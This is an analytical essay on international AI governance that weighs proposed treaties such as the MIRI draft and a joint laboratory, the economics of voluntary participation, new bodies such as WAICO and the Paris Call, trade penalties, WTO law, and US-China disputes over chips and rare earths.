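Suppose a country with no plans to build frontier AI refuses to sign because it does not want American and Chinese inspectors in its data centres. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. They would also need the coalition's permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in modern smartphones. The country could still rent computing power from members, unless they banned that too. It would be clearly worse off than if the coalition did not exist,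 even though it had never threatened anyone.

The drafters' better defence is that states have a right to protect themselves. If superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a government that pursues it endangers people in every other country, and those countries need not wait for its consent to stop it. This argument is strong if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe. But it justifies coercion and does not make joining voluntary. It also justifies action against a secret superintelligence project much better than it justifies limits on smartphone chips.

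The United States and China would have a real choice about joining, because the treaty could not begin without them and they would write its rules. Most other governments would have to choose between being supervised and being excluded. The conditional treaty is easier to call voluntary, but partly because it leaves outsiders free to build whatever they like.

### Would governments ever agree?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Bessent's insistence on keeping that lead suggests that Washington would reject the treaty today. An American president might also suspect that a Chinese proposal for a halt was just an attempt to catch up.

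They reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that governments can begin with less. In the first of several stages, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give each other advance notice of their largest training runs. Limits on training would come later. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed in September is a small step in this direction, but advance notice would require much more openness than either government has offered.

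Supporters also point to public opinion. Miotti cites YouGov polls of the British and American public in which 82% wanted to slow AI development and 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. Such general questions are a poor test of whether voters would accept Chinese inspectors or fewer new products, but the answers suggest that a politician who proposed some limits would have support.

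Delay would make the limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If the models in use when a treaty began could do a large part of AI research themselves, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as who was training new ones. That would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. A treaty delayed until there is political will may therefore have to be even stricter, and so less popular.

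### Who would control the controllers?

All these limits need a powerful enforcer. Under the MIRI draft, two governments, one of them a one-party state, would decide which AI research the rest of the world may do. Governments could also use their lists of AI researchers and their control of data centres against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest shared controls, narrow legal powers and transparency as protection.

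The comparison holds if someone is likely to build superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is decades away or impossible, the world would have accepted a lot of surveillance to prevent something that was not about to happen. A fixed end date would limit how long that surveillance lasted, but the draft has none. It requires a review every three years, which all members could attend, but the United States and China would have to agree to any change.

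MAGIC would concentrate power even more, since it would have the only frontier models and help enforce the ban on everyone else's. It would have an interest in keeping competitors out and judging its own work leniently. The United States similarly had a single commission that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974. An AI body could avoid some of this conflict of interest by leaving enforcement to a separate inspectorate.

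### The danger of the exempt laboratory

A monopoly laboratory would also be building the technology that everyone else had banned as too dangerous, so the ban would protect nobody if the laboratory made a mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on the laboratory's caution and security to prevent one. Under their proposal, it would keep sensitive systems off the internet, and its staff would work in separate groups and face prison for leaks. Without competitors, it could stop whenever it could not prove that the next step was safe.

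They recognise that centralising research could slow it down, because many independent groups would probably find solutions faster than one. A small network of fewer than ten laboratories might help, but would be harder to secure. They also recognise that safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For example, a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest existing models much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore have to check its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Those states would then get less than they might have expected when they joined.

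Scher and colleagues doubt that any institution, however careful, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so they would not open such a laboratory now. However, their draft treaty lets its technical body approve training runs that would otherwise be banned, for purposes it considers safe, such as medical AI, unless the United States or China objects. If the two governments wanted a joint project, they could try to fit it into this exception or amend the treaty.

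Another answer is to limit the joint laboratory too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations for a joint laboratory and cap the laboratory's own models at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The conditional treaty has no exemption for an international research institute, so a joint laboratory would face the same audits and pauses as a private company. States could still found one under those rules, but the governments that paid for it would not get a monopoly.

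## Would enough countries join of their own accord?

No higher authority can order a state to join an international body or stay in one. A voluntary research body therefore lasts only if each member does better inside than outside, given what everyone else is doing. Economists have studied this condition for decades, mostly in pollution treaties. Their findings give little reason to expect states to join simply because they would all gain.

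### What the economic models show

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining if the other states' choices stayed the same.

Barrett uses two models, and in both, when many countries share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would achieve by acting separately. In the first model, the number of members, the treaty's terms and the outsiders' behaviour all depend on each other, so tougher terms may mean fewer members. In the second, the same countries face the same problem repeatedly and can punish a cheat by cooperating less afterwards. Barrett counts only punishments that the other countries would still want to carry out after the cheating, because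 a country that expects to be forgiven won't be deterred.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, find that cooperation can fail even with perfect enforcement. The Coase theorem holds that people who can make binding deals at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, one that leaves no shared gains unused. Dixit and Olson object that earlier accounts left out the choice each person makes, before any bargaining, about whether to take part. A deal binds only those who do. In their simple model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small bargaining costs prevent the efficient one.

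Their argument shows a gap in many plans for AI, which put most of their effort into verification, or checking that states keep an agreement. Perfect inspection would stop members from cheating, but it would not bring in a state that never signed. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) makes the same distinction and argues that climate treaties must enforce both participation and compliance.

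### An example with ten countries

Suppose ten equal countries can join a research body. Joining costs each member 4, and each member's work adds 1 to every country's benefit, including its own. A country that joins therefore pays 4 and gets back only 1 from its own membership, however many others join. So no country joins, even though each would gain 6 if all ten did.

Now suppose the body can restrict its benefits to members. If it has k members, each gets k − 4, and outsiders get nothing.

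| Members | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider if everyone benefits | Gain for each outsider if only members benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | – | – |

If countries benefit whether or not they join, the last country gets 9 by staying out and only 6 by joining. It joins if only members benefit, because it would then get nothing by staying out.

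Bargaining helps a little when everyone benefits. Suppose that, as in Dixit and Olson's account, countries first decide whether to join the talks, and those that join can then make a binding deal. Five countries would agree to go ahead and gain 1 each. None of them would stay away, because the other four could only break even and would presumably not go ahead. But if six joined, any one of them could stay away and gain 5 from the others' work, instead of the 2 it would gain by taking part. The body would therefore stop growing at five members.

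Those five would gain 1 each while the five outsiders gained 5 each. The total is 30, half of what full membership would bring. Every country would rather be one of the outsiders, so all ten might wait for someone else to start, and then the body would never form.

### Keeping benefits for members

Restricting benefits to members gives states a good reason to stay in a large body but little reason to start one. In the example, a state benefits from joining only if at least four others join too, so its government has to believe that they will.

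Leaks make it harder to get enough countries to join. If outsiders get half of what members get, a country is better off joining only if at least seven others already have. Members would leave a body of five, because each would gain 1 by staying and 2 by leaving.

Countries can easily get the benefits of AI without joining the body. If it releases its models openly, everyone can use them, and even if it keeps them closed, there are free models only slightly behind the best. A state that wants a useful model and does not mind a short delay has little need to pay for membership.

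A state can also wait for others to build a model and then buy access. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that voluntary bargaining can fail even over club goods, because some countries may profit by letting others pay for the good and then negotiating access. AI seems especially open to this, since a model costs a great deal to train and very little to license to one more customer. Once the members had paid for the training, any licence fee above the running costs would be extra income. CERN discourages waiting by charging late members for old equipment, but a state could buy a licence to use a model without becoming a member.

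Safety is the hardest benefit to reserve for members. If a joint laboratory prevented an accident that would have harmed the whole world, outsiders would be as safe as members. Members could hide their safety methods from outsiders, but outsiders would then build more dangerous models, and members would share the danger. A body can therefore attract states by offering members medicines, computing time and commercial licences, but it cannot easily do the same with safety, which many of its supporters want most.

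### Waiting until enough states have joined

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, under which they take effect only after a set number of states ratify them. A clause requiring five members would solve the starting problem in the members-only version of the example. A country would lose nothing by signing early, and once the fifth country signed, every member would gain.

If everyone benefits, a higher threshold looks even better. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when all ten countries have joined. Each country then knows that staying out will stop the whole project, so it signs, because it gains 6 by joining and nothing by staying out.

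However, the other nine might not keep their word. If one country refused, they could scrap the clause, go ahead without it and gain 5 each, while the country that refused would get 9. That country may well expect them to do so, since a threat that hurts those who make it is easy to disbelieve. Barrett's second model is built around this problem. The highest threshold that the signatories would stick to is five, so the clause gets the body no further than bargaining did.

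Treaty drafters can require certain kinds of members, as well as a minimum number, before a treaty takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed 55 ratifications, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the remaining countries could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which gave Moscow a strong bargaining position. The treaty took effect in 2005, more than seven years after governments agreed on it.

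A similar clause for AI could count computing power. According to the October 2025 figures in Abecassis and colleagues' memo, the United States had about 78% of the combined computing power of the G7 countries and China, and China had 17%. A 90% threshold would require both countries to join, which would make the treaty worth having but let either one block it. The United States alone would meet a 50% threshold. If an AI body also took seven years to start, its limits and research plans would probably be out of date.

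### Payments and access for poorer states

Some states would stay out because they would give up too much by joining. AI benefit sharing is meant to change this by giving them money, computing power or access to models. One version is MacAskill's plan to reserve a tenth of a consortium's equity for all states in good standing.

Suppose that, in the members-only example, one country has few engineers and no data centres, so joining would cost it 11 instead of 4. It would lose 1 by becoming the tenth member, but its membership would be worth 1 to each of the other nine. If each of them paid it 0.25, it would gain 1.25 overall and they would still gain 0.75 each.

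Payments work less well if countries benefit from the research whether or not they join. The same country would get 9 by staying out, so it would want more than 10 to join, while its membership would still be worth only 9 to all the others combined. Even an affordable payment rewards reluctance, and a government that was about to join for nothing may hold back once it sees others being paid.

Poorer states also have reason to care what form the benefits of joining would take. A supplier can cut off access to a model running in its own data centre whenever relations worsen. Chips in the recipient's own data centre, and engineers who know how to use them, are much harder to take back.

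The larger weakness is that these payments go to countries that are not in the race. The payments could make a body fairer and more legitimate, and perhaps persuade many governments to accept its safety standards. But no realistic payment would compensate the United States for giving up its lead, or China for giving up its attempt to catch up.

### Why power matters more than numbers

Unlike the ten countries in the example, real countries are not equal. Suppose two strong countries each add 4 to every member's benefit, while the other eight each add only a quarter. Membership is still worth 10 to each country if all ten join. If only the eight weaker countries joined, each would give up 4 for a benefit of 2. The two strong countries could form a body by themselves, for a net gain of 4 each.

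Barrett's pessimistic result is about resources that many countries share, but very few countries can build frontier AI, which is one reason for optimism. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that when there are only two players and they can contract freely, the outcome is efficient even if participation is voluntary. With more than two, voluntary participation can make an efficient outcome impossible. On this reasoning, Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, with only the United States and China as partners, has a better chance than a body that needs dozens of willing members.

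But the result assumes that contracts are binding, and no court could make either superpower honour one. Governments would have to rely on the threat of future punishment, as in Barrett's repeated game. That threat works only while both governments expect to keep dealing with each other, and a government hoping for a decisive lead may not expect that.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has since founded a body that is very easy to join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Some reports give the number as 28, probably because they leave out China.

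The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Iran, Vietnam, Brunei and others signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) from the Chinese business news service 第一财经.

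Which countries stayed out matters more than how many joined. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*, a Russian report, lists the original signatories, which do not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. China is the only member with companies near the frontier of AI. The organisation therefore lacks the American companies that build the leading models and the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms that the chip industry depends on.

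Members get help and opportunities to cooperate, and they accept few duties. According to 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a reprint of a Chinese state television report, the organisation's top priority is building members' AI skills through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source development and support the United Nations' role in governing AI. The report also says that joining will not affect governments' cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

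The members' reasons for joining fit that offer. Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that Kazakhstan's government wanted access to good practice and a way to narrow the technological gap, and that the organisation covers only civilian uses of AI. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hoped membership would help sell Russian products abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). WAICO can probably serve these ordinary national interests without asking anyone to slow down.

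WAICO's training and contacts are mostly club goods, since the organisation can choose whom to teach. But outsiders can also use its open-source models. If open-source work became WAICO's main achievement, a state would have less reason to join for technology and might join mainly for influence or good relations with China.

Signing the agreement does not make a state a member, and few states have gone on to ratify or accept it. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on 6 November, and Russia's government accepted it later that month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it is uncertain whether the organisation legally exists yet.

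In October, Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site, reported that China had also invited the European Commission to join and that the Commission had told national experts about the offer, citing the Brussels news outlet Rapporteur. The EU already belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, but WAICO's assurance about cooperation with others suggests that the EU could belong to both. European membership would help the organisation more than another dozen small states would, because it would bring in research money, a large market and the home of ASML, though it would not bring in the United States.

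### The Paris call

France tried to reach the leading companies as well as governments. On 9 November 2026, President Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online, including US Treasury Secretary Bessent and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety.

Its commitments are more specific than WAICO's known commitments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a Paraguayan report, the signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of human control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection and warn each other of serious incidents.

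Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks, to let qualified independent experts examine the models, and to be able to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Six states signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that joined them. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not listed as signatories. China was not among the governments reported to have attended.

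A refusal to sign does not always mean opposition. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The call remains open, so both countries could still join.

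Libnanews also notes that the French presidency's announcement set no timetable or sanctions. A company that stopped publishing its test results would presumably face little more than embarrassment. In that respect the call resembles many earlier efforts, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* criticises for relying on voluntary commitments or loosely defined principles.

The company signatures still have value. Six governments with few frontier developers between them could not have forced OpenAI or Anthropic to promise outside testing. These American companies could sign the call without waiting for the US government, which would not be possible with a treaty between states. But a company can drop such a promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and Miotti had a similar fear about the companies' own safety policies.

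### Were the members bought with weak duties?

The ten-country example shows why a founder might choose weak duties. Suppose that a modest agreement costs each member only 0.1 and adds 0.2 to every country's benefit. Every country joins without persuasion, because its own membership brings it 0.2, which is more than the cost. Each gains 1.9, for a total of 19. The demanding body had only five members but produced 30. With other numbers the modest agreement would produce more, so the size of the membership alone doesn't show whether an agreement has succeeded. Success depends on how much the members do that they would not have done anyway.

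So far, governments seem to have joined WAICO in large numbers while giving up very little. This makes sense for most members, which have no frontier AI to restrain and want help using the technology. WAICO may give them that help. But none of its reported duties would make China develop AI more slowly, and the United States has made no commitments to WAICO.

Countries do not always join, even when the duties are weak. The Paris call carries no reported penalty, yet only six states signed it. An earlier declaration, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, had 61 signatories, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. At that summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against regulation that would hold AI back and said the United States wanted to keep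 its lead. A government with that aim may see even a mild declaration as a first step towards rules it does not want.

Many states and some leading companies have joined bodies that demand little of them, but the United States and China have not joined the same one. Economic theory predicts something close to this. A state with little to lose will join for a small benefit, but a state that is ahead will accept limits only for a large benefit or out of great fear.

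Supporters of modest bodies can answer that such bodies are a beginning. Barrett advised dividing the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, and the problem of governing AI could be divided too. States could share incident warnings under one agreement, testing methods under another and basic research under a third, without waiting for a single treaty that everyone would sign. The United States might join the agreement on incident warnings even if it rejected the others, since it has already agreed to an incident channel with China.

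The ozone treaties developed in roughly this way. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to cooperate on research but did not have to cut their use of any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added the cuts two years later, along with the ban on imports from states that did not join.

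## Does shutting out non-members start a trade war?

The Montreal Protocol's import ban gave states a reason to join, even though they would benefit from a healthier ozone layer whether or not they joined. MacAskill's consortium and the MIRI draft rely on similar pressure. In theory, such penalties can persuade almost every country to join, as long as outsiders don't retaliate.

### A club with tariffs

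The theory comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff would be the same percentage for all goods, however much pollution they caused. A tariff based on each product's emissions would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so foreign tariffs on electricity would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

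Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. He tried four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. For each combination, he looked for a set of members that no region or group of regions would want to change.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
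| $50 | 2% | About 3, with unstable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with unstable membership |

Stricter targets make membership much more expensive without increasing the tariff's harm to outsiders. Mild tariffs can therefore keep countries in a club with modest targets, but not in one with strict targets. An AI body that asked its members to test their models and report accidents might resemble the $25 club. A body that asked the United States or China to stop building frontier models would be more like the $100 club, and a small penalty would be unlikely to persuade either country to join.

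The American figures show why countries join. If the other rich countries had already joined at a price of $25, joining without a tariff would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff on non-members, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. Of that $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs and $36.7 billion from charging tariffs on countries still outside. The second gain arises because the model assumes that a small tariff benefits the country that charges it.

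By the same reasoning, outsiders would gain from charging small tariffs on members, but Nordhaus assumes they don't charge them. He would amend international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a country that refused to join the club could also refuse the amendment. If the United States gained nothing from its own tariffs, joining would still leave it $7.4 billion better off, but a fairly small loss from retaliation could turn that gain into a loss. Nordhaus warns that the plan could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

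He nevertheless called the club "a voluntary agreement" in a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), a research institute near Vienna. This is fair in one respect. As long as the tariffs are low, outsiders in his model are usually better off than they would be without the club, because they gain more from the members' lower emissions than they lose from the tariffs. An AI body could make the same claim only if it made outsiders safer, which would be much harder to measure.

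Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, get a less hopeful result from their own mathematical model of the club. Without payments between countries, the club has at most three members. If members can pay outsiders, half of all countries join, and if outsiders can make payments too, full membership becomes possible. Nordhaus left payments out because he expected disputes over sharing the gains to break up the club. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either model's exact numbers.

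### Certifying countries

A similar plan for AI would use safety standards in place of the carbon price. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its own regulators held AI developers to agreed minimum standards. The organisation could also monitor companies directly for governments that wanted help.

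Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those states. Later, enforcing these bans might become a condition of certification.

That condition addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would rather leave enforcement to others. Under this plan, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues observe that states could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

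The plan requires less of outsiders than MacAskill's consortium or the MIRI draft. A country could keep its AI companies and let its own regulators inspect them, which would protect commercial secrets. It would qualify by meeting a standard rather than by buying shares or accepting a halt. But the plan covers only civilian AI, so certified states could go on developing military AI as fast as they liked.

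The ban on importing goods made with AI could also grow to cover most manufactured products as more companies adopt AI. A carmaker, for example, might use it to design engines, schedule its factory and answer customers' questions. A ban that broad would be a far heavier penalty than a 2% tariff and would give outsiders much more reason to retaliate.

Banning chip exports costs a country's own companies sales, whereas a small tariff may benefit the country that charges it. Nordhaus warns against penalties that hurt the countries imposing them, because those countries will be tempted to lift them.

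### Adding penalties and retaliation to the example

The ten-country example shows how much depends on retaliation. In the version where everyone benefits, each member gives up 4 and adds 1 to every country's benefit, including its own, so joining leaves a country 3 worse off. Suppose the members impose a penalty of 3.5 on each outsider. A country then loses 3.5 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so once there is a member to impose the penalty, every other country joins.

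But suppose each outsider can retaliate in a way that costs every member 1.

| Members | Gain for each member without retaliation | Gain for each member with retaliation | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 | – |

With six members, the four outsiders retaliate and each member loses 2. A member that left would gain 1.5, which is the 5 it would get with five members remaining, minus the 3.5 penalty. With nine members, each gains 4 by staying and would gain 4.5 by leaving. Staying is better only when all ten countries are members, because each gains 6 inside and would gain 5.5 outside. No country would want to start the body, because the first member would face retaliation from the nine others. The only stable outcomes are that every country joins or none does.

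One country that refuses to join under any terms could therefore break up the body. The other nine would each prefer to leave, and each departure would add another retaliator. The nine could stay together if they raised the penalty above 4, or if retaliation cost each of them less than 0.5. In practice, though, a heavier penalty might provoke heavier retaliation.

Non-members differ greatly in how much harm they can do by retaliating. A small country without major exports might be unable to retaliate, while China could stop selling minerals that members need. A body that wanted to use trade penalties would be much safer with China as a member.

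### Why the ozone ban caused little conflict

The parties to the Montreal Protocol later extended the import ban to some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

Several things kept the ban from causing a trade war. The chemicals made up a small part of world trade, and companies were developing substitutes. The main producers, including the United States, Japan and the European Community, joined early, so outsiders had little power to retaliate. The treaty also let members exempt a non-member that showed it was obeying the limits, so a country could avoid the ban without joining.

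Poorer countries also had ten extra years to phase out the chemicals, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from the effect of the money, but together they gave large developing countries good reasons to join.

Members also considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but didn't contain them, such as electronics cleaned with them during manufacturing. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods made with AI would be at least as hard to enforce, because customs officers can't test a shirt to find out whether it was designed with AI.

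The AI chip market is much larger and more important to governments than the market for refrigerator chemicals was. A government could accept a new coolant without fearing that its rivals would use the old one to dominate it. AI chips also have few good substitutes. The ozone ban is therefore an encouraging precedent for a narrow penalty, such as a ban on models that have not passed agreed tests, but a weaker one for a ban on chips.

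### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, generally requires members to treat each other's goods equally and not to ban imports or exports. An AI body that discriminated against outsiders would need an exception.

Article XX allows measures that protect human life or health, or conserve natural resources, if governments don't use them to discriminate unfairly or to disguise protectionism. In 1998 WTO judges accepted the purpose of an American ban on shrimp caught without devices that let sea turtles escape, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. They upheld a more flexible version in 2001. An AI body would probably have a better case if it let outsiders meet its safety standards in their own way, as Trager and colleagues' plan would, than if it required them to join.

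Article XXI, the security exception, is broader. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include a war or "other emergency in international relations", and trade that directly or indirectly supplies armed forces. Since armies can use AI chips, a government could argue that either condition applies.

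Governments disagree about who decides whether the security exception applies. The United States maintains that each country judges its own security interests. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that judges could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security argument for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling had no practical effect.

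China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security. But China can use the same argument to defend its controls on minerals that go into weapons. So the WTO's security exception, which may make a club's penalties legal, can also make retaliation legal.

WTO members can also agree to waive the normal rules. They did this in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which governments certify rough diamonds to keep armed groups from profiting from them. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. A waiver for AI would be clearer than an argument about security, but it would need broad support, including from some countries that might face the penalty.

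### Chips and minerals

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China's response shows how a powerful country reacts when another cuts off its supply, although no international body imposed the controls.

In December 2024, the Biden administration tightened its restrictions on chip technology and equipment. China then banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in chips and defence systems. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many people saw the ban as retaliation.

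The dispute grew after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements, metals used in magnets, electric motors and weapons. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

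On 29 September 2025, the United States announced that it would extend its export blacklist to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Ten days later, China extended its controls to foreign manufacturers. Antena 3's Romanian report *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* says that companies outside China would have needed China's permission to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earth materials. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that Trump then threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

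Within three weeks the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year and later suspended its December 2024 ban, but kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile* reports that the United States also delayed the blacklist rule.

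This was clearly a trade war, but chips were only one cause. The two governments were also arguing about ordinary tariffs, farm goods and shipping. The events show that technology controls can contribute to a trade war, but not that they would have started one alone.

The truce depended partly on a tacit understanding, described in NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. American officials complained that deliveries were too slow. Estimates of the shortfall vary widely. Channel 24, a Ukrainian news outlet, cites customs data showing that rare earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, puts them about 75% below their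 level before the controls, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, a Japanese reprint of a CNN report.

The US government strained the understanding again with its rule of 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

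China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November it extended its suspension of the mineral ban by two months. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, says China was showing some patience and still had many options. The next day, the United States proposed a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which could double if trade talks collapse. In Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*, a former American trade official describes the higher rate as leverage to obtain minerals and sell farm goods.

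China does not retaliate against every restriction. It seems more likely to wait when it has a truce to protect and can still use the same threat later. Each government also depends on something the other can withhold, which makes both cautious but lets either do serious harm if it stops being cautious. An AI body that imposed a chip ban would probably have to weigh the same risk, unless its members had first found other sources of minerals.

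### Pax Silica

The United States has also begun to organise the countries that supply AI hardware. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate work on minerals, chips, data centres and AI models. The State Department says the initiative "is not about isolating others", according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* (2026), though critics see it as a coalition against China.

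The Pax Silica declaration does not bind members as a treaty would. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 signatories and describes Taiwan as a participant that has not signed. On 15 November 2026, ten members, including Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom, signed another declaration in San Francisco. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a reprint of the official announcement, they promised to set up working groups on supply chains, security and the use of AI, and supported working together to enforce their controls on sensitive technology.

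Membership has brought little protection from American trade measures. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration, the chip rule put it on a list of five countries whose companies need licences for advanced chips. The rule exempts shipments to American-owned companies there that meet reporting requirements, but not to Singapore's own companies. Ten days after the signing, the United States proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Japan and 20% on Singapore, the same rate as for China. Singapore said it was "very disappointed", according to WPXI's *China and other U.S. trading partners hit back*.

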